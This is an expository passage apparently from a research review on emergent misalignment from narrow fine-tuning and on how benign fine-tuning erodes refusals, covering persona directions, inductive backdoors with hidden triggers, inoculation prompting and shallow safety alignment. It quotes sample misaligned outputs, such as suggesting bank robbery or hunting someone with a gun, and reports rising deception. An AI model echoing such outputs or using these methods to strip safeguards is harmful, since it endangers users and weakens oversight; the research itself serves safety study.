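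Two control datasets helped to show what the model had learned. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The teaching control is more informative because it trained the model to give the same answers as the original dataset did. An assistant that slips flawed code to an unsuspecting user seems malicious, but Betley and colleagues suggested that the new requests explained the answers without implying bad intentions.

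*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found a problem with this control. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the questions were worded as requests for class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching dataset stayed almost as low. In GPT-4.1, at least, the innocent explanation had confined the effect to prompts that resembled the training data.

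Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found more misalignment on all six of their tests, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, on deception. They also trained versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, on secure and insecure code, and had each complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The secure-code version completed the sentence with ending the friendship, and the insecure-code version with tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

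### Bad advice, old birds and odd tastes

Training on wrong answers in subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested this in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each subject, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers in any one subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the data would be less likely to notice them.

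The same team produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This dataset contained no wrong answers for the model to copy.

The evidence on text written by people is more mixed. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from such data only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment than the most up-voted ones, but even the up-voted answers caused some. Some of the misalignment that seems to come from bad data may therefore come from fine-tuning itself.

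The update can also be very small. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built simplified test cases from datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with the financial advice. Both teams multiplied the adapter's output by a scaling factor of 256, so the update was not necessarily weak, even at the lowest possible rank. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on the three kinds of advice gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 percent of prompts outside the subject they were trained on.

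Some narrow datasets have broad effects without containing any bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues call this weird generalisation. In their best-known example, from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), each prompt is a request to name a bird, and each answer is one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. After this training, GPT-4.1 answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were someone from the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in open models.

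Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a way to make this effect strong in two small open models. They put the name Michael in front of every request for an old bird name and trained on 600 such examples. At most 10 percent of the answers to general questions from "Michael" then sounded nineteenth-century. Next they added 20,000 requests from "James" or "Alice", answered with bird names from the same book that are still in use. The rate for Michael rose more than sevenfold, to 71.9 percent in one model and 77.3 percent in the other, and stayed low for other names, although one might expect harmless examples to dilute the effect. The researchers argue that the name and the bird question always appear together in the first dataset, so nothing in it ties the old-fashioned style to the name in particular. The added examples supply the missing contrast by pairing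 bird questions with other names and modern answers.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* also describes a dataset containing 90 questions and answers about personal details, such as a fondness for Wagner, that are harmless individually but together match Adolf Hitler's biography. These 90 share an unusual formatting instruction and are mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When a prompt contained that instruction, GPT-4.1 tuned on this dataset gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of cases and became broadly misaligned. Without the instruction, the model behaved normally.

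Training a model on unusual aesthetic preferences can have a similar effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular preferences, such as enjoying out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular preferences did not.

### Directions that track character

The leading explanation is that the model already represents character traits, and that narrow training strengthens one of them. A base model has learned from text by many kinds of people, and someone who gives reckless medical advice is probably reckless about money too. If the model represents recklessness the same way in every subject, training that strengthens it in one subject will strengthen it in all of them.

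Researchers look for such a representation as a trait direction, a direction in the activations whose strength tracks a character trait. A simple way to find one is to run the model with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it to be evil, then with one that tells it to be kind, and subtract the average activations:

v = mean(h | evil prompt) − mean(h | kind prompt)

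where h is the list of activations at some layer. Researchers can then measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model along v. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, the work that introduced these "persona vectors" found a strong correlation between that movement and how much the model showed the trait. It also found that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more malicious.

To test whether the direction causes misalignment or only correlates with it, Wang and colleagues changed the model's activations directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction and most of them inactive at any given moment. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in misaligned models and added each in turn to the activations of the original GPT-4o. Ten had a particularly strong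 effect on misalignment. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on code. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did much the same with four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused as many as 62 percent of its answers to be misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features come from pretraining.

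None of this explains why training doesn't just make the model bad at one thing. According to a proposed explanation summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a general change fits the training data better than a narrow one and is more stable, so training tends to reach it first.

### Removing and adding a persona

The most direct test of the trait-direction account so far is *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Wang and colleagues found their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf took the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning could not have created them.

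The model first wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then fed the answer back to it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subjects and kept the four directions that captured most of the difference in each subject. These sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Most of what they shared was distinct from differences in writing style, which Nadaf measured separately.

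Together such directions span a subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, then

h′ = h − UUᵀh

removes the part of the activations h that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest alone. Nadaf applied this at every step of fine-tuning on harmful advice. Ordinary fine-tuning had made 27.7 percent of answers to a broad set of questions misaligned. With the subspace removed, the figure was 0.0 percent. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent.

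In the reverse test, Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had received no harmful training. As the amount added increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 percent, well above the rate fine-tuning had produced. Nearly all the answers were still coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

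In a third test, Nadaf left the activations alone and removed the subspace from the gradients, so that training could not change the weights in ways that wrote directly into it. This made almost no difference. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction. One likely reason is that a layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights. Even if training cannot change how a layer writes into the subspace, it can change what earlier layers pass on, so the same weights write something different there. A developer therefore cannot block a trait simply by blocking weight updates in the direction that represents it.

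The 0 percent result has a serious weakness. Removing the subspace also eliminated the behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which fell from 90.2 percent of in-subject answers to zero. Losing that behaviour matters little here because it was harmful advice, but Nadaf cannot tell whether the procedure removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning had finished was much less effective, preventing only about a third of the misaligned answers. All these results come from one model.

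### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a model showing emergent misalignment is generalising in the ordinary way, by applying what it learned to prompts that it already represented as similar to the training data. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona.

They tested this with 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt they took the starting model's activations a and compared them with the average activations μ over the training prompts:

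distance = 1 − cos(a, μ)

where cos is the cosine similarity. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the closer a prompt had been to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect ordering, and for the models before harmful training it was close to zero.

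That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the response to any single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating the correlation, which smooths out much of the variation. They also reported the layer that gave the best result. For the advice datasets, prompts near the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. But the correlation also held for the insecure code, where nearby prompts did not tend to be more open-ended. Zhang and colleagues, who used a different method and did not group the prompts, found that activations from before fine-tuning could explain roughly 20 to 50 percent of the variation in alignment scores.

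Li and colleagues also challenged the idea of a universal misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions they extracted from models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3 percent. Nadaf found near-identical shifts in three independently trained models, but all three were trained on advice, and Li and colleagues also found agreement between models trained on advice.

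Finally, they compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil. Harmfulness always fell with distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models but followed no consistent pattern in the instructed ones, so fine-tuning evidently had a different effect from the instruction.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Distance predicts which prompts will get a harmful answer, but doesn't explain why a model trained on flawed code would praise violence. The trait account explains the kind of answers the model gives better than it explains why they vary so much between questions. Even in Nadaf's experiments, the rate of misalignment after ordinary fine-tuning ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others.

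An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues fits a mixture of the two. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when they asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent were when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The bad behaviour had spread well beyond recipes, but only to prompts with something related to the sea. The researchers suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts.

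### How robust the effect is

Whether narrow training causes broad misalignment depends a good deal on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became significantly more misaligned both times than copies trained on secure code. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect seems to require a very large model mainly when the training data is insecure code, since bad advice has misaligned many models a tenth of that size.

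The format of the data matters too. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in different forms. In the code version of the recorder example, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the answer about out-of-tune recorders. Across the datasets they tried, the code versions caused an average of 52.5 percent less misalignment than the advice or conversation versions. This may partly explain why insecure code has such a weak effect in many open models.

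Rao and colleagues studied recovery by training a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The original misalignment didn't depend on the difference in length, so the result casts doubt on claims about easy cures more than on the effect itself. The researchers also found that a standard test of compliance with dangerous requests barely detected the misalignment, which is a separate effect from weakened refusals.

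Even the teaching control does not reduce misalignment in every model. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the two insecure-code datasets, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned after the original version and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the teaching version. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-4o.

With effects this small and changeable, a misalignment rate means little without a matched harmless control, that is, a model trained in the same way on the same prompts with good answers. Domingues and colleagues built such controls for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets and trained eight open models on each. They also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using about 3,200 test items, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

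Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. This is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 60 to 77 percent, for example, gives a Δ of 0.425.

The controls showed almost no increase, so the bad answers in the data, rather than the prompts or the act of fine-tuning, caused most of the change. But the models differed enormously:

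| Model | Average of all eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Some of these differences may not reflect how prone the models are to misalignment. Ministral lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8's unusual design meant LoRA could reach the attention step in only 16 of 64 layers, which may have protected it. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once. Susceptibility had no clear relationship to model size.

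The results also show how much the usual eight questions can miss. On average, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to them, yet discrimination had increased by 0.18. Models trained on wrong maths also gave no misaligned answers, but deception had increased by 0.31. A developer who got harmless answers to those questions from a tuned model could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

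### What reduces the spread

The best-studied remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then omits the instruction when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they began every training example with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without the instruction.

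The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced broad misalignment from insecure code, from examples of cheating on tests, and from unpopular tastes in art. In one smaller model the rate fell from about 20 to 3 percent. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction of similar length and wording that mentioned no fault didn't have this effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This would also explain the teaching control, where the user's request makes the bad answers less surprising.

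But the behaviour can remain in the model after inoculation and return under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the evil-assistant instruction, then tested it with harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". It gave misaligned answers under several of them, whereas a model trained on secure code did not. The result was even clearer with the Hitler dataset, where the inoculating instruction was about adopting an unexpected character. Most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler under normal conditions, but they did so nearly every time when the researchers put the instruction back, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt tends to bring the behaviour back more strongly the closer the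 activations it produces are to those produced by the original instruction.

Training a model on answers it wrote itself seems to reduce misalignment under the inoculating instruction. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, 11.6 percent of its answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent when it was trained on another model's. Adding ordinary data can increase misalignment under the instruction. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating, all with an inoculating instruction, and its misalignment rate under that instruction was 6.7 percent, about the same as before training. When four-fifths of the examples were ordinary ones without the instruction, the rate was 15.7 percent. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that teaches the model to separate off bad behaviour at an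 earlier stage of training. This variant lowered misalignment outside the trained subject from 41 to 17 percent, about as much as ordinary inoculation prompting did.

Mixing in harmless data has a similar drawback even without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model looked almost perfectly safe on the usual questions, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. But when they told it to format its answers as Python code, the misalignment rate was 25 percent, and it was still 22 percent when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code.

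Training on harmless data afterwards works better. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress misalignment from insecure code on their tests. When Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000, the misalignment rate under the Python instruction fell to 0.41 percent. That was still about ten times the rate without the instruction, but for most purposes it is a large improvement.

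Another option is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, that copy had already learned 93 percent of the task. With GPT-4o, where they could not save intermediate copies, a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss in task performance. Stopping early is easy and inexpensive to try, but the chosen copy could still be more misaligned than its counterpart, because a real difference can be too small to be statistically significant. In one of the two most affected models, the early copy also did as badly as the fully trained one under hostile prompts.

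There is also evidence that shorter training mostly reduces the spread by teaching less. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice in one subject and measured how often they gave it there (p_in) and in another subject (p_out). Over many settings, the two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. The slope β says how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) mostly moved models along the same line. So did the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which is further evidence that LoRA does not confine a change to its subject.

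Training only some of the layers did change the slope. For unsafe medical advice spreading to home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. If, in both cases, 10 percent of the home-repair advice is unsafe when 50 percent of the medical advice is, then training that raises the medical rate to 84 percent raises the home-repair rate to about 26 percent with the first layers and 18 percent with the last. Training only the last layers may therefore give developers some protection, but this also depends on the trait. When Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues trained models to flatter users who asked about law, the models flattered users about as much in other subjects, whichever layers were trained.

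## How harmless training data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data, meaning data that contains nothing harmful and isn't meant to weaken safety, can make an assistant less likely to refuse dangerous requests, though developers often assume such data is safe. When researchers fine-tuned safety-trained assistants on harmless data and then sent them dangerous requests, many refused fewer of them than before. The size of the drop varied greatly between models, and some became more cautious instead.

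These experiments measure how deep fine-tuning reaches by how broadly it changes behaviour, using requests unrelated to the training task. Unlike emergent misalignment, weakened refusals matter only when somebody asks for something harmful.

### The first demonstration

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. They trained each model for one pass through the data and used Meta's recommended settings for Llama.

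They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

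Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, but more passes through the data did not always do so.

Alpaca and Dolly are general-purpose datasets, so they are not much like a company's own data. When Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) repeated the Alpaca training on Llama-2-7b-Chat in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, the model got no better at following instructions, so a developer would have had little reason to do it. Fine-tuning the same model on GSM8K's school maths problems did improve its accuracy, from 20.3 to 33.4 percent, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model fully complied with from 2.75 to 11 percent. That test probably overstates the average loss of refusals, because the researchers chose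 four kinds of request on which fine-tuned models tended to do badly.

### The first few words of an answer

The best-known explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way rarely go on to help.

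Safety training can therefore achieve a lot by changing only the opening of a model's answers. The researchers compared the chat model with its base model token by token on harmful answers and found much higher KL divergence over the first few tokens than later. They suggest this is because ordinary safety training rarely covers what follows a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't start to help and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

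In most harmless datasets, the answers begin by doing what the user asked. Training on them makes such openings more likely, and if this carries over to dangerous requests, little may stop the model from completing the answer.

To test whether the opening matters this much, Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the fine-tuning procedure to protect the first five tokens. In ordinary training, the gradient from every response token counts fully. They multiplied it by

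wₜ = 2 / (1 + (pₜ/qₜ)^βₜ)

where pₜ and qₜ are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and the starting model give to the training token at position t. At first the two are equal, so wₜ is 1. As training makes the token more probable, wₜ falls, and it falls faster if βₜ is large. They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable as it was, its weight is about 0.02 if βₜ is 2, but still 0.89 if βₜ is 0.1.

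| Training task | Starting model | Harmful answers before | After ordinary training | After protected training | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Writing database queries | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
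| | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| School maths | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 63.3 | 63.6 |

The Llama results support the explanation, since protecting five tokens prevented most of the loss of refusals. This protection only slightly reduced the gains from fine-tuning, except in maths, where the gain shrank by about a quarter. But Gemma lost almost no refusals even under ordinary training, although its safety training was also concentrated in the first few tokens. Shallow safety training therefore seems to allow the loss but doesn't always lead to it.

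The explanation also suggests that model providers could deepen safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues further trained the Llama model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This model lost fewer refusals than the original when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of safety training that suppressed unsafe answers between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did.

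### Drifting into sensitive directions

A more mathematical explanation concerns the path that the weights take during training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, begin with an argument that harmless training should be safe. Let Δ be the total change in the weights. For small changes, the damage to a safety skill, measured as KL divergence from the starting model's answers, is approximately

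damage ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the probabilities of those answers respond to movement in each direction. If F is large in only a few directions, then only movement along those directions does much damage. A random move in a space with billions of dimensions would almost entirely miss them.

Springer and colleagues argue that training can start out clear of the sensitive directions and still curve into them. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t,

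Δ ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term does no damage. But the second term may still have one.

A model with two weights, a and s, shows how this works. Suppose that only s affects safety, that both weights start at 0, and that the fine-tuning loss is −a − a·s. At the start, the loss changes with a but not with s, so training moves only a. Once a is above 0, raising s also reduces the loss, so training moves s too. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about t²/2. If the damage is s², it is about 0.000025 at t = 0.1 and 0.0004 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time makes the damage about 16 times as large.

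The theorem generalises this example to cases where safety depends on a few sensitive directions, the initial gradient is nearly perpendicular to them, and Hg has a substantial component along them. In these cases, the distance moved in the sensitive directions early in training grows at least in proportion to t², and the damage grows at least in proportion to t⁴. This could explain why refusals sometimes seem to fail suddenly.

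The loss that Springer and colleagues call inevitable follows only if the theorem's conditions hold. They confirmed that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but did not measure Hg in a real model because that takes too much computation, so the third condition, on which the new argument depends, is untested. The theorem also defines damage more broadly than a loss of refusals, since a model that still refused but in different words would count as damaged.

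Their experiments tested a simpler idea, that updates do more harm when they overlap with the sensitive directions. They measured this overlap by calculating a compressed form of ΔᵀFΔ for two models fine-tuned on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was clearly lower for ordinary data, such as chat summaries and maths, than for bad medical or financial advice. With LoRA, which customers are more likely to use, the overlap was not clearly related to harmfulness. The researchers suspect that this is because of the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found.

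### Drift during training and risk scores for examples

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a model's weights throughout training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They first made two unsafe copies of the starting model, using different datasets, and one especially safe copy. The differences between the copies' weights and the starting weights gave them two danger directions and a safety direction. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights moved along each direction.

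The model moved steadily in both danger directions and hardly at all in the safety direction. It moved fastest early on, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 (higher is safer). Later the movement slowed, but the score dropped below 1. This fits the sudden failure that the curvature argument predicts. But the argument also predicts that movement in the sensitive directions starts slowly and speeds up, and here it started fast and slowed down. The two teams define the relevant directions differently, so this does not refute the argument. Wang, Zhang and colleagues think that a model can tolerate a certain amount of drift and fails once it drifts further.

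They also used such directions to give each training example a risk score. For an example z, they calculated the change ΔWₘ(z) that a single training step on it would make to each adapted weight matrix m, then added up

cos(ΔWₘ(z), Dₘ) − cos(ΔWₘ(z), Sₘ)

over all the matrices, where cos is the cosine similarity, D is a danger direction and S is the safety direction. A high score roughly means that an unsafe copy finds the example's answer more probable than the safe copy does. Using cosine similarity removes the effect of the step's length, which had given short answers high scores even when they did little damage. The team tested the method on three models and two datasets. They report that the scores also carried over to other model families and sizes, and from LoRA to full fine-tuning. If so, some harmless examples are considerably riskier than others, although nothing in their content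 would look harmful to a reader or a content filter.

### The same data in nine languages

The most extensive recent measurements come from Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They had Gemini write 1,000 harmless examples in English, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then used LoRA to train six small assistants (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language version. They tested 357 models, counting repeated runs and variations, on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a model should refuse, in both English and the training language.

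The table shows how often the three smallest models complied when tested in English.

| Model | Before | Trained in English | Trained in Portuguese | Trained in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Qwen also answered fewer ordinary requests after training, which suggests that it had become worse in general, so its drop is probably not an improvement in safety. The main settings were fairly aggressive. With the LoRA update scaled to a quarter of the strength, Gemma complied with 37 to 45 percent of the requests, less than in the table but still more than before training.

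Gemma-3-4B had the largest relative increase. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training in English barely changed its compliance in English, and after training in other languages it generally refused more in English. A developer who tested the Portuguese model only in English could conclude that it had become safer.

The increase in other languages may come partly from better language skills, since the models often complied less in those languages before training. The training data was also imperfect, especially in Irish, where reviewers judged 17 percent of the translations inaccurate. Smaller tests on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters also had mixed results. After training, the Llama model complied more in English, while the Qwen models generally complied less.

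Neither general ability nor the size of the change inside the model reliably predicted safety. As compliance with harmful requests rose, scores on a standard knowledge test rose in Gemma-3-1B but fell in Llama-3.2-1B. In five of the six models, English training produced the largest shift in the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, yet it often changed compliance the least.

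### Safety scores that change between runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked whether such measurements are repeatable. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and Alpaca five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training.

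After four passes through Dolly, a Llama model might comply with 73 or 82 percent of the SORRY-Bench requests, depending on the seed. Some of that gap came from randomness in how the models write their answers. When the team tested the same model repeatedly, its score varied, generally more after fine-tuning than before. One tuned model, asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, criticised the user in one run and wrote the abuse in another. The Llama models also complied more on average at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

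A small difference between one test before fine-tuning and one after is therefore hard to interpret. If two equivalent training runs can differ by 9 points, a remedy that seems to make a 5-point difference may have had no effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found increases of roughly 12 to 26 points, which are probably too large to be due to chance, although their exact sizes are uncertain.

The choice of test can matter even more. After Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on maths, it fully complied with 0.26 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, but with 11 percent of the requests in their own set.

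Fraser and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about how much fine-tuning reduces safety. They describe their two open models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the pretrained versions. If they used those, part of the increase may come from base models learning to answer questions. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had already trained as an assistant, and it complied with fewer harmful requests afterwards. They suspect this was because OpenAI had added safeguards to its fine-tuning service.

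In one control, they had Llama answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on its own answers. Compliance with harmful requests rose far less than it did with the original answers. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from content or format that is new to the model, not from fine-tuning itself.

### Adding examples of refusals

The oldest common remedy is to mix refusals into the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and up to 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers. Adding a few hundred of the safety examples, about 3 percent of the data, made the models much safer without lowering their scores on standard tests. With 2,000, LLaMA 7B became overcautious and responded badly to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

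Bianchi and colleagues showed that a few examples can teach base models to refuse, but they did not test whether such examples preserve refusals a model already has. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested this by adding the same kind of examples to the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8 percent with no safety examples to 21.8 percent with 250, 19.7 percent with 500 and 22.1 percent with 1,000, all still far above the starting model's 5.5 percent.

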